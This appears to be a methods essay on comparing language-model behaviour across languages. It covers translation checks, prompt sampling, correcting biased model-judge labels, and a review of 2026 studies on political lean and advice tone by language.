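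Yin also told the translating model to preserve every mistake in the answers, because correcting the worse answer could change which one should win. Translators of the phone repair shop plan need the same instruction. If the Hindi translator changed "from the first week" to "after a few weeks", the Hindi plan would be more sensible than the Russian one and would deserve a better review.

In back-translation, a second translator who has not seen the source translates the text back into the original language. This reveals omissions and reversed meanings, but it misses distinctions that the original language doesn't make. The Hindi forms *bataiye*, *batao* and *bata* differ in formality, but all come back into English as "tell me". A skilled back-translator may also fix a clumsy sentence without noticing. A word-for-word translation often comes back closer to the source than a natural one does,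 so choosing the translation that comes back closest can favor translationese.

The procedure in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) carries that risk. Won and Hu used software to translate each of 600 English advice questions 32 times into each of 12 languages, then translate every candidate back into English four times. Of the five candidates whose back-translations were on average most similar to the original question, they kept the one whose similarity varied least. The average similarity for the selected translations ranged from 0.876 in Japanese to 0.976 in Spanish, out of a maximum of 1. These figures suggest that the meaning mostly survived, but they do not show whether a Japanese speaker would write the questions that way. The lower figure for Japanese could also come from errors in translating back into English.

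Back-translation also raises false alarms. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) built prompts for political texts out of short phrases, which a model translated into 15 languages. Two other systems translated the words that set the requested stance, such as "supporting" or "critical of", back into English. Only 70 of the 450 results matched the original word exactly, but another 129 were synonyms from the same list. More seriously, a model used as a judge flagged a possible reversal of meaning in 29 of 225 stance words, and a prompt with such an error could ask for the opposite of what was intended.

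Bilingual raters can judge more than either check covers. They should see the two versions side by side without knowing which is the source, and rate separately whether the facts, the question, the writer's confidence and the politeness match. They should also mark any version that reads like a translation. The researcher can plant a few known errors to test whether raters notice them, and should set the passing score in advance.

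Researchers need to check the ratings of individual translated prompts as well as the average. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested how a user's fluency in English affects replies, people rated how well 100 translated prompts preserved the original meaning, with a mean of 4.13 out of 5. Even with a mean that high, several prompts could be badly distorted and need repair. Raters also disagree with one another. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026), bilingual raters compared the reasoning in pairs of replies. Their agreement was 0.41 for English and Chinese and 0.58 for English and Spanish, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Short prompts should be easier to compare than chains of reasoning, but it would still be wise to use at least three raters.

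### How far wording alone moves the replies

Two competent translations of the same request can get different replies, so the most direct control is to repeat the whole test with a second, independent translation. If Hindi replies are 0.20 standard deviations warmer than Russian replies with one translator's prompts and 0.05 warmer with another's, the choice of translator accounts for much of the result.

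Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation per language, so, as they acknowledge, their estimated effect of language includes the effect of those particular wordings. As a partial substitute for multiple translations, they compared prompts that used different synonyms within the same language. They measured where a model's neutral text fell between its own arguments for and against a policy. Changing one synonym moved this position by 0.163, and changing the language moved it by 0.284. A new translation would change more than one word, so wording could account for a substantial part of the 0.284, though some of the changes might cancel out.

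Researchers can also compare the effect of translating a prompt with the effect of paraphrasing it in the same language. Sun and colleagues reworded English questions from three reasoning tests and gave both versions to two models. For 272 of 337 questions, the reasoning was more similar between the two English versions than it was, on average, between English and the other languages. This is good evidence that changing the language affects the reasoning more than rewording does. But the researchers used one paraphrase per question and did not repeat identical prompts, so they could not tell how much of the difference between the English versions was random. A fuller design would measure how much replies typically differ when a prompt is repeated exactly, paraphrased, and translated.

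Paraphrases are an imperfect baseline. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that two paraphrases usually carry slightly different information, and argues that there is no theoretical reason for a language model to treat them more alike than a sentence and its translation. If "I need an honest opinion" becomes "Please tell me what's wrong with this plan", the founder's request has changed.

The sets of prompts being compared should also have the same number of wordings. In a test of mythology knowledge, *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) compares a mixed set of five local-language and five English wordings with a set of ten English wordings. Across 12 models, the mixed set produced at least one correct answer for 50% of the questions, against 45% for the English set. Comparing the mixed set with only five English wordings would have confused the benefit of a second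 language with the benefit of more attempts. When the researchers required at least six correct answers out of ten, the English set did better, by 17% to 13%.

These controls measure variation between wordings, but they can miss a bias that all the wordings share. If a translator makes every Hindi prompt a little too formal, that translator's Hindi paraphrases will probably be too formal as well. A second translator or the deliberately informal versions may reveal the problem.

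### Freezing the prompts and running the test

Once the prompts pass the checks, the researcher saves the exact texts and stops editing them. Otherwise, the researcher could easily keep revising a Hindi prompt until its reply looked right. Any trial runs with the model should use other requests.

Each prompt then goes into a new conversation. Baluta kept the model version fixed, used no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), and collected all the replies within one calendar week in case the model changed. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) randomized the order of the requests so that a temporary fault would not affect only one language. Chupilkin also stopped requests from being rerouted to another company's servers. Results collected this way may not match what people see in a consumer app, which usually adds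 its own instructions.

The same settings can affect replies differently across languages. A 1,000-token limit may cut off a Hindi reply sooner than an English one, because models generally need more tokens for the same content in Hindi. The researcher should set the limit high enough that no reply reaches it.

Tests of longer conversations have a more basic limitation, because a second message has to respond to the first reply. Suppose the scripted second message is "What is the biggest risk?", and 70% of the first replies in Russian have already named the biggest risk, compared with 40% in Hindi. The question will be redundant more often in Russian, so the second replies may differ because the script fits the Hindi conversations better. A vaguer line, such as "Tell me more", fits almost any reply, but it leaves out the thanks, objections and corrections that send real conversations in different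 directions.

The researcher can instead supply the entire preceding conversation, including translated assistant replies, and test only the next reply. This gives both languages the same history, but the model might never have written those earlier replies. Neither design estimates the gap over a whole conversation, so results from scripted later turns belong in a separate table from those for first replies.

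### Why prompts are a sample

Sending a few prompts hundreds of times each is cheaper than paying for good translations of many prompts, but it doesn't show whether the results would hold for other prompts. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named the error of assuming they would the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers would compare, for example, how quickly people recognized two types of word, using a short list of each. Their statistics showed whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words. Clark used "language" to mean the words and sentences in an experiment, which correspond to the prompts in an audit.

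The effect of language will differ between requests. Hindi replies might be much warmer than Russian ones about a quarrel and no warmer about a business plan. Let s_p be the standard deviation of these true differences across requests, and s_r the standard deviation of repeated replies to the same prompt. With R replies to each version of a request, the average for each version has a variance of s_r²/R, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2s_r²/R. Variation between requests adds s_p². Averaging over P independent requests divides the total by P, so the standard error of the estimated gap is:

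SE = √[s_p²/P + 2s_r²/(P × R)]

Suppose s_p = 0.5, s_r = 1, and the researcher can afford 1,000 replies per language:

| Prompts | Replies to each version | Standard error | False positives if the analysis ignores s_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.164 | 59% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.067 | 19% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.050 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.047 | 6% |

An analyst who ignored s_p would calculate a standard error of 0.045 in every row. The last column shows how often that analyst would report a significant gap at the 5% level when the average gap across all such requests was zero. With ten prompts, this would happen more than half the time.

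More replies per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.5/√100 = 0.050 however many replies are collected, while 500 prompts reach that level with two replies each. Those 500 prompts give a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 0.16, whereas 100 prompts with ten replies each give the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.22. However, 500 prompts cost five times as much to translate and check. Under the same assumptions, a study the size of Baluta's, with 12 prompts and three replies to each, would have a standard error of 0.28 for the gap between any two languages.

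The researcher doesn't need to know s_p in advance. They can average the replies to each version, take the difference within each pair, and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √P. The resulting standard error covers both sources of variation. Chupilkin did something similar with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine by repeatedly resampling both the pairs and the replies. Because those topics were not a random sample of all possible claims about the war, the calculation only shows how much the results would vary across similar topics.

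The formula also requires the prompts to be independent. Five hundred prompts made by changing the names and numbers in five templates contain far less information than 500 separate requests, so the analysis should treat each template as a group. Similarly, if one person translates all 500 prompts into Hindi, adding another 500 by the same person will not average out that person's habits. Dividing the requests at random among several translators would let the researcher estimate how much the gap varies between translators.

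## Scoring replies in different languages by the same standard

Paired prompts can hold a request constant across languages, but someone still has to decide which replies are warm. In most recent studies a language model does this. Measurement invariance is the condition that the same behaviour gets the same score in every language. For a yes-or-no mark, it requires two equalities:

P(marked warm | reply is warm, language A) = P(marked warm | reply is warm, language B)

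P(marked warm | reply is not warm, language A) = P(marked warm | reply is not warm, language B)

The top line compares the labeller's sensitivity (the share of warm replies it catches) between the two languages, and the bottom line compares its false-positive rate. The labeller can make errors and still meet the condition, as long as each rate is the same in both languages.

### How a labeller can create a gap

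Suppose 40% of replies are warm in both languages, and the labeller wrongly marks 10% of the other replies as warm. It catches 90% of the warm replies in language A but only 70% in language B. The reported rates are:

A: 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.42

B: 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.34

The study reports a gap of 8 percentage points because the labeller misses more of the warm replies in B, although the assistant behaves identically in both languages. Adjusting for the kind of request does not remove the gap. If half the requests concern personal troubles and get warm replies 60% of the time, and the other half concern work and get them 20% of the time, the measured gaps will be 12 and 4 points. These still average 8, and an analyst might conclude that language matters most when users are upset. A matched-pair audit would find the same 8 points, because the labeller would make the same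 errors even when both replies in a pair are equally warm.

If scoring has the same error rates in both languages, the errors cannot create a gap, but they shrink a real one. With 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

A labeller's overall accuracy reveals little about whether it scores replies in different languages by the same standard. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, and compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. Judged against another model's labels, the automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. Those two rates come from only 38 and 21 replies, so chance may explain much of the range. A comparison of 300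 matched cases gives stronger evidence. When the follow-up expressed confidence in the model's knowledge instead of neutrally asking it to reconsider, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher according to the scorer, but only 2.3 points higher according to the other model's labels. The scorer had overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8).

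### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often the labeller errs in a language, they can work backwards to the true rate. Let θ be the true rate of warm replies, p the rate that the labeller reports, q₁ its sensitivity, and q₀ its specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Then p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

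θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.42 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.40 for A and (0.34 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.40 for B. Each language needs its own error rates, because using the average sensitivity of 80% for both would give 0.46 and 0.34, a wider gap than before the correction.

To estimate the error rates, people have to label enough warm replies by hand in each language to estimate q₁, and enough others to estimate q₀. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both. They suggest labelling about ten replies of each type as a pilot, then labelling more of whichever type adds more uncertainty.

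The correction is unreliable when the labeller is poor, because the denominator approaches zero and magnifies every error. It can also produce accuracy figures above 100%, as it did for 30 of 35 figures in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which treats them only as a sign that the correction had failed. Small hand-labelled samples make the corrected figures imprecise. Crayton had 48 labelled replies per prompt, and one corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

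### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average directly instead of estimating the two error rates. The researcher draws a random sample of replies from the log, has people label them, and calculates:

corrected rate = machine's rate in the whole log + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

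In language B, the machine fails to label as warm 12% of the log that is warm, and wrongly labels as warm another 6%. The human labels therefore average 6 points higher than the machine's, which raises the estimate from 34% to 40%. In language A, the human labels average 2 points lower, which reduces the estimate from 42% to 40%. This correction removes the machine's bias, and the large number of machine labels keeps the estimate precise.

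A refinement called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the Rogan-Gladen correction, gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. With the error rates in the example, and a log large enough to make other uncertainty negligible, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Margin of error for the gap with 200 human labels per language | Human labels per language for a margin of 2 points |
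|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.6 points | 4,600 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±10.0 points | 5,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.3 points | 2,650 |
| PPI++ | ±6.7 points | 2,270 |

With two hundred labels per language, therefore, only the last two methods can show that an 8-point gap comes from the labeller, and only barely. The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two replies is better. According to their formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone.

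However, prediction-powered inference needs a hand-labelled sample that resembles the log. If the sample for B came only from conversations about personal troubles, where 60% of replies are warm, the human labels would average 14 points higher than the machine's, and the corrected rate would be 48%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased here if the labeller's error rates are the same in the sample and the log.

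Privacy rules may prevent people from reading a random sample of the conversations being studied. Researchers could instead hand-label public conversations from a collection such as WildChat. The share of warm replies would probably differ between the two sets, so the Rogan-Gladen correction would be the safer choice. Its assumption could still fail if warmth is harder to recognize in one set than in the other.

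Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also proposed in 2023, applies a similar correction to each reply. Let m be the machine's label, h the human label, and π the probability that the researcher selected that reply for hand-labelling. A reply that nobody labelled by hand keeps the score m, and one that somebody did gets:

m + (h − m)/π

If the researcher selects one reply in 50 to check, a selected warm reply that the machine missed gets a score of 50, because it stands in for the missed replies that nobody checked. Individual scores can look strange, but their average is correct. The analyst can use the scores in a regression that holds task and topic constant, which corrects the labels and adjusts for differences between users in one analysis. The researcher can also select long or ambiguous replies more often, as long as each reply's chance of selection, π, is known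 and above zero.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If Hindi and Russian readers differ on what counts as warm, the corrected scores will reproduce that difference exactly.

### How model judges handle different languages

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models judge text differently depending on its language. Both concerned the quality of answers instead of their warmth.

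Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven models 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each model had to choose the better of a right answer and a wrong one, with no ties allowed. When both answers were in the same language, the models were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two models did little better than chance. The differences between languages were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business, which are closer to the conversations where warmth matters.

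When one answer was in English and the other was not, most models favored the English answer, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore language. The preference depended partly on the language of the question. When the question was not in English, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favored English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favored the non-English ones.

Models may favor English text because it is more predictable to them. Zhou and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation. Language explained some of the rest, particularly for languages with little training data.

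Yin had four other models pick the better answer in each of the 419 translated test items and in the English originals. In a further test, the models compared an English answer with its own Chinese translation, where the right verdict was a tie. The results for English and Chinese were:

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed in Chinese | English version preferred to its translation | Chinese translation preferred |
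|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 3.7% |

The changed verdicts are weaker evidence of a language effect than the loss of accuracy, because just swapping the order of the two answers in English changed 12.1% of verdicts on average. All four judges were less accurate in Chinese, although mistakes in the machine translation could account for some of the loss.

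Yin found no preference for English, and Zhou and colleagues did. The studies used different judges, and the option to call a tie may also have mattered, since a small preference shows up more often when a model has to choose. The direction of the bias depends on the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which collected 1.07 million scores from four models in 27 languages, found that prompting judges in the language under evaluation raised some judges' scores and lowered others' on identical content. Averaging over the judges hid this difference. Researchers therefore need to test the labeller they use rather than borrow a bias estimate from another study.

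A second labeller is a useful but limited check, because two models with similar training data could share the same bias. Won and Hu had two models score the style of the advice in their study, and the models agreed on the direction of all five overall differences.

### Anthropic's checks on its labeller

According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked the labelling in its 20-language study by manual review and by testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages. If the labeller rates the Hindi version of a conversation as warmer than its English version, the difference must come from the labeller or the translation rather than the assistant's behaviour.

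The test can detect a labeller that consistently marks text in a particular language higher or lower, and with more translations it can detect smaller biases. Suppose the labeller changes its mark for a given value in 10% of translated conversations. The margin of error for one language would be about 2 percentage points if every conversation was translated into every language, and about 6 with 100 conversations per language. For a value that appears in 40% of conversations, 6 points is more than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is large enough to matter when the three Claude models differ by only a few tenths of a standard deviation.

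The test could still miss several kinds of bias. A translated conversation expresses the warmth of the original in ways the translator chose. Replies that Claude writes in Hindi may express warmth through idioms, honorifics or jokes that rarely appear in translations, and the labeller could misread these. A translator that makes every reply more formal could also cancel out a labeller's bias toward Hindi, so the marks would agree even though the labeller is biased. The test also covers only eight languages, which leaves most of the 20 untested.

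Anthropic Insights is a tool that uses Claude to read conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one. Anthropic's August 2026 guidance for outside researchers warns that the tool can overstate problems. If a question calls for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one even where the assistant behaved well. The instructions for describing groups of similar conversations add to this by stating that descriptions of harmful behavior are "slightly preferred". As a result, the tool may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

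Anthropic therefore recommends including an option such as "nothing notable" and using fixed categories instead of these descriptions to measure how common a behavior is. The July study marked each value as present or absent, which avoids the worst of the problem. But the tool's published accuracy figures come from questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic had not done the same validation for questions about the model's behavior or the user's emotions, which include questions about warmth.

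If a labeller overstated a behavior equally in every language, comparisons between languages would be little affected. If it overstates more in some languages than in others, comparisons of rare behaviors are distorted most. Suppose an assistant flatters users in 2% of conversations in each of two languages, and the labeller catches 90% of these cases. If its false-positive rate is 5% in one language and 10% in the other, the measured rates of flattery will be 6.7% and 11.6%. Most of the flagged conversations in both languages are false positives, and the gap between the measured rates comes entirely from the difference in false-positive rates.

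### Original text, translation or bilingual readers

One way to avoid a labeller that works differently in each language is to translate every reply into English and score the translation. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, scores text after it has been translated into another language and back. Model judges agreed with people about equally well for languages with plentiful, moderate and scarce data (correlations of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.78). This is encouraging for the scoring step, but the judges saw only English, so the result does not show that translation preserves warmth. Translation into English would lose the difference between *aap* and *tum*, for example, and a translation system might soften blunt replies more in one language than in another.

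| Method | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the original language | Keeps idiom, politeness and form of address | The labeller may apply a different standard in each language |
| Translate, then score | One labeller reads one language | Translation may add or remove warmth, and its quality varies between languages |
| Ask bilingual people | The same person scores both languages | Bilinguals may react differently from other native readers, and they always know which language they are reading |

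Human readers are also inconsistent. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), agreement among people who rated generated Estonian dialogues was only 0.385 on coherence and 0.321 on fluency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The raters found the dialogues logical but too formal, with phrases that seemed translated from English. That stiffness would probably make a reply feel colder, and a reader who scored only an English translation could easily miss it.

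Translating in both directions gives more information than either method alone. Suppose the labeller scores every reply in its original language and again after translation into the other:

| | Text in Hindi | Text in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Replies originally in Hindi | 60% marked warm | 54% marked warm |
| Replies originally in Russian | 56% marked warm | 50% marked warm |

The raw gap is 10 points (60% − 50%), but it falls to 4 points when the labeller reads both sets of replies in the same language, whether Hindi or Russian. The other 6 points come from the language of the text being scored. If translation made every reply colder by the same small amount, the gap measured in Hindi would differ from the gap measured in Russian, but their average would still be 4 points. The average would be wrong if translation into Hindi added warmth and translation into Russian removed it, so bilingual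 readers still need to check a sample of the translations.

For most audits, it makes sense to score replies in the original language, correct the scores with labels from several bilingual readers, and use translation as a check. If the three approaches show gaps in different directions, the study has not established a gap.

### Equal wording or equal effect

Even a perfectly consistent reader needs a definition of "equally warm". It could mean that two replies contain the same kind of language, such as praise and polite phrases, or that they have the same effect on native readers. Suppose Hindi speakers expect a compliment before any criticism and regard it as routine. A Hindi reply with a compliment and a Russian reply without one would then differ in wording, but might leave the two founders with the same impression of their business plan.

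Anthropic describes warmth in Hindi as politeness and affirmation, which are mostly matters of wording. Comparing wording suits a developer who wants to know how the model's text varies. The reply's effect on readers matters more for finding out whether a founder is being misled. To measure that effect, a researcher could have native readers read only the reply and then rate how likely the business is to succeed. Some content is also easy to compare without judging tone. For the phone repair shop plan, a labeller can record whether each reply points out that the savings cover only rent.

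However, readers in different countries may use a rating scale differently. Anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed for international surveys, address this by having everyone also rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people. In their best-known example, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the descriptions.

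For an assistant, each reader would rate a few fixed sample replies as well as the reply under study. Suppose the average ratings, from 1 (cold) to 10 (warm), are:

| | Hindi readers | Russian readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cool sample | 4 | 2 |
| Neutral sample | 6 | 4 |
| Warm sample | 8 | 6 |
| Assistant's reply | 7 | 5 |

Both groups of raters place the assistant's reply halfway between the neutral and warm samples. The Hindi reply's raw warmth rating is 2 points higher because the two groups use the scale differently.

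The method assumes that readers apply the same scale to the samples and to the assistant's reply. It also assumes that each sample is equally warm in both languages, which is harder to defend here because the samples are themselves text. A literal translation of the neutral sample would keep the wording the same, but to keep the effect the same, native speakers would have to write each sample to fit a description, such as what a polite stranger would say about the plan. The researcher still has to choose between these two standards, but readers of the study can see from the samples which one was used, and a second team can replace the samples and check whether the gap remains.

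## What paired tests across languages have found

Several studies from 2026 sent models the same or nearly the same requests in different languages. Most of the requests concerned politics, where a researcher can judge which side a reply favors. A few studies examined advice and tone, which are closer to the warmth and rigor that Anthropic measured in its logs.

### Political text in 16 languages

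For *Clash of Languages* (November 2026), Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, gender and public transport. Each combination of model, language and topic, which they call a cell, has ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A typical prompt is for a news article about climate change that focuses on mitigation and supports environmental policies.

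The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sets of arguments. They embedded each passage and trained a simple classifier to tell that cell's arguments for the position from its arguments against. The classifier scored each neutral passage from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for), and the cell's average score is its "neutral point". Because the scale comes from the model's own writing in each language, no labeller has to apply one standard to both Thai and English.

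The drawback is that the scale itself can move. Suppose the neutral text sits at 0 on some fixed scale, with the arguments against and for a position at −10 and +10. If the model hedges its argument against the position more in another language, putting it at −5, the midpoint shifts to 2.5. The neutral text is then a third of the way from the midpoint to the argument against. This is a realistic concern because the models hedged their arguments against a position more than their arguments for it in every language.

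To check the scores, three people rated passages in four of the languages. Their ratings of single passages correlated only modestly with the scores (0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters), but the averages for each topic correlated more strongly (0.51 to 0.77).

The variation in the scores divides up as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of all variance |
|---|---|
| Passages within the same cell | 88.0% |
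| Language in combination with topic | 6.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% |
| Language alone | 1.0% |

Only 12% of the variance is systematic variance between cells. Language accounts for 62% of this systematic variance, topic for 26% and the model for 12%. For the same model and topic, two languages typically differ by about 0.4 of the standard deviation among individual passages, which is similar to the gap in caution between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's logs.

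The variation within cells comes mostly from the prompts. Each of a cell's ten neutral passages answers a different prompt. One prompt may ask for an editorial and another for a report, and they may focus on different aspects of the topic. When the researchers reran five models with minimal randomness in the replies, the share of variation within cells fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. Comparing one Thai reply with one English reply would therefore provide very little evidence about the effect of language.

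Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that no language has a fixed lean, because language matters mainly in combination with topic. For example, Chinese and Portuguese were far apart on public transport, in the same direction for all 11 models, but closer together or reversed on most other topics. However, the political meaning of being "for" something changes with the topic. A language that made every model more conservative would move the text toward the case for defense operations and against migration. Those shifts would partly cancel in the language's average and appear as a combination of language and topic. Warmth has the same direction whatever the topic, so this result is a poor guide to whether replies in one language could be warmer on every topic.

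In a separate test, a model judge compared arguments for and against the same position and rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven. Most of the uneven pairs favored the argument for the position, and they were most common on gender, immigration and climate change. Another judge found far fewer uneven pairs. The test concerns bias between topics more than between languages.

### What the 11 models had in common

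The effect of language was similar across models. The average pattern of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61. The models may have learned similar things from each language, but the similarity could also come from their identical prompts.

Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts once into each language. If the Thai word it chose for "regarding" sounds slightly skeptical, all 11 models may write more skeptical text, and their agreement will look like an effect of the Thai language. The researchers' automated checks flagged 124 phrases as doubtful, 94 of which were words that set the requested stance. Replacing such a word with a synonym in the same language moved the neutral point about twice as far as switching models did.

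The prompts also differed in content between languages, because Amayuelas and colleagues drew a separate random set of ten, out of 125 possible prompts, for each language and topic. All the models shared the set, so an unusual draw for Greek texts on crime would shift every model and look like an effect of Greek. The paper estimates that up to 45.3% of the variance within cells comes from effects that a prompt has on all the models. Averaging over ten prompts leaves a tenth of this, or about 4% of all variance, which would end up in the 6.4% for language in combination with topic. Without that 4%, language would account for about 43% of the systematic variance and the model for 18%, a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 5. Adjusting for the aspect of the topic barely changed the results, but this doesn't rule out such an effect, because the aspect explains little of the variation between prompts.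 Using the same ten prompts in every language would remove the problem.

### Disputed questions about Ukraine and China

Chupilkin (September 2026) asked models to score their agreement with fixed statements, so the study needed no labeller. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rated 20 statements about the war in Ukraine ten times in each of 112 language and script conditions, giving 67,200 scores. The statements formed ten pairs. In one pair, one statement is that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and the other is that Russia's foreign policy does. The measure, which ranges from −100 to 100, is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones.

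The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

Subtracting one side's score from the other's cancels a general tendency to agree more in some languages, but it does not correct for poor comprehension. Suppose a model that understands the statements gives the two sides 10 and 80, for a balance of −70. If it understands them poorly in another language and moves both scores halfway to 50, they become 30 and 65, and the balance is −35. The model would seem to lean more toward Russia only because it was less certain. This could explain much of the result for Sango, which has little text online, but it is a poor explanation for the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian or for the result in Chinese.

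Chupilkin also matched the languages to countries. Scores that leaned more toward Russia correlated with more favorable public opinion of Russia across 35 countries (r = 0.57) and with less aid to Ukraine across 41 donors (r = −0.71). One possible reason is that the models learned from text written in those countries. They may also guess where the user lives and adapt to local opinion.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the influence of training text more directly. They continued training Llama 2, an open-weight model, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The scripted news had the strongest effect on answers in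 Chinese, and the effect spread mainly to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. The experiment shows that text in one language can change a model's replies mostly in that language, though commercial models train on a very different mixture of text.

The researchers then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. They translated every reply into the other language so that evaluators could compare two texts in the same language without knowing which was the original. On questions about China, nine research assistants chose the reply to the Chinese question as more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. On other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. This figure should also have been higher if the Chinese questions or the translated replies had simply sounded more positive. When a model judged the replies, the share for questions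 about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, in versions from early 2024. Correcting the judge's errors with human labels changed the estimates little.

Waight and colleagues also used prompts from real users. They took 822 Chinese messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Every model they tested again replied more favorably in Chinese than in English. The English versions were always translations, so translation may have contributed to the gap. Still, the gap appeared with the kind of message a deployment log contains, as well as with questions that researchers wrote.

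The pattern extended beyond China. One comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. Where the press was less free, models tended to portray the government more favorably in that language than in English. The result held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

### Advice, agreement and tone

Won and Hu used questions closer to the everyday requests in Anthropic's logs, taking 600 from a public forum on problems with friends, partners, family and colleagues. Eight models had to choose whether to confront the other person, disengage, or redirect the conflict, for example through mediation or compromise. The models also answered the English questions while posing as a native speaker of each of the other 12 languages.

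| Recommended action | Question in English | Question in another language | English question, native-speaker persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengage | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Changing the language reduced confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while giving the model a persona reduced it by only 1.8. The models' associations with speakers of a language may therefore explain only part of the effect of using it. The test is loose because a persona changes who the model pretends to be rather than what it infers about the user. The questions were also written in English and machine-translated into the other languages, which could have softened the conflicts.

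The study also found that longer replies in the other languages were more formal, more emotionally expressive and more attentive to the relationship than the persona's longer English replies, but used fewer positive words. A single warmth score could hide this mix. Won and Hu translated the replies into English before scoring them, so some of the differences may come from translation.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) varied the country but not the language. Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4 for advice in English on 55 subjects, with and without a sentence naming one of 12 countries. Naming a country modestly changed how Claude framed its advice, but had almost no effect on the values behind it. In the earlier audit, by contrast, stating "I am from India" made advice more collectivist. Pourdavood chose subjects on which countries disagree most, such as homosexuality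 and abortion, and Claude may hold firmer positions on these than on family obligations.

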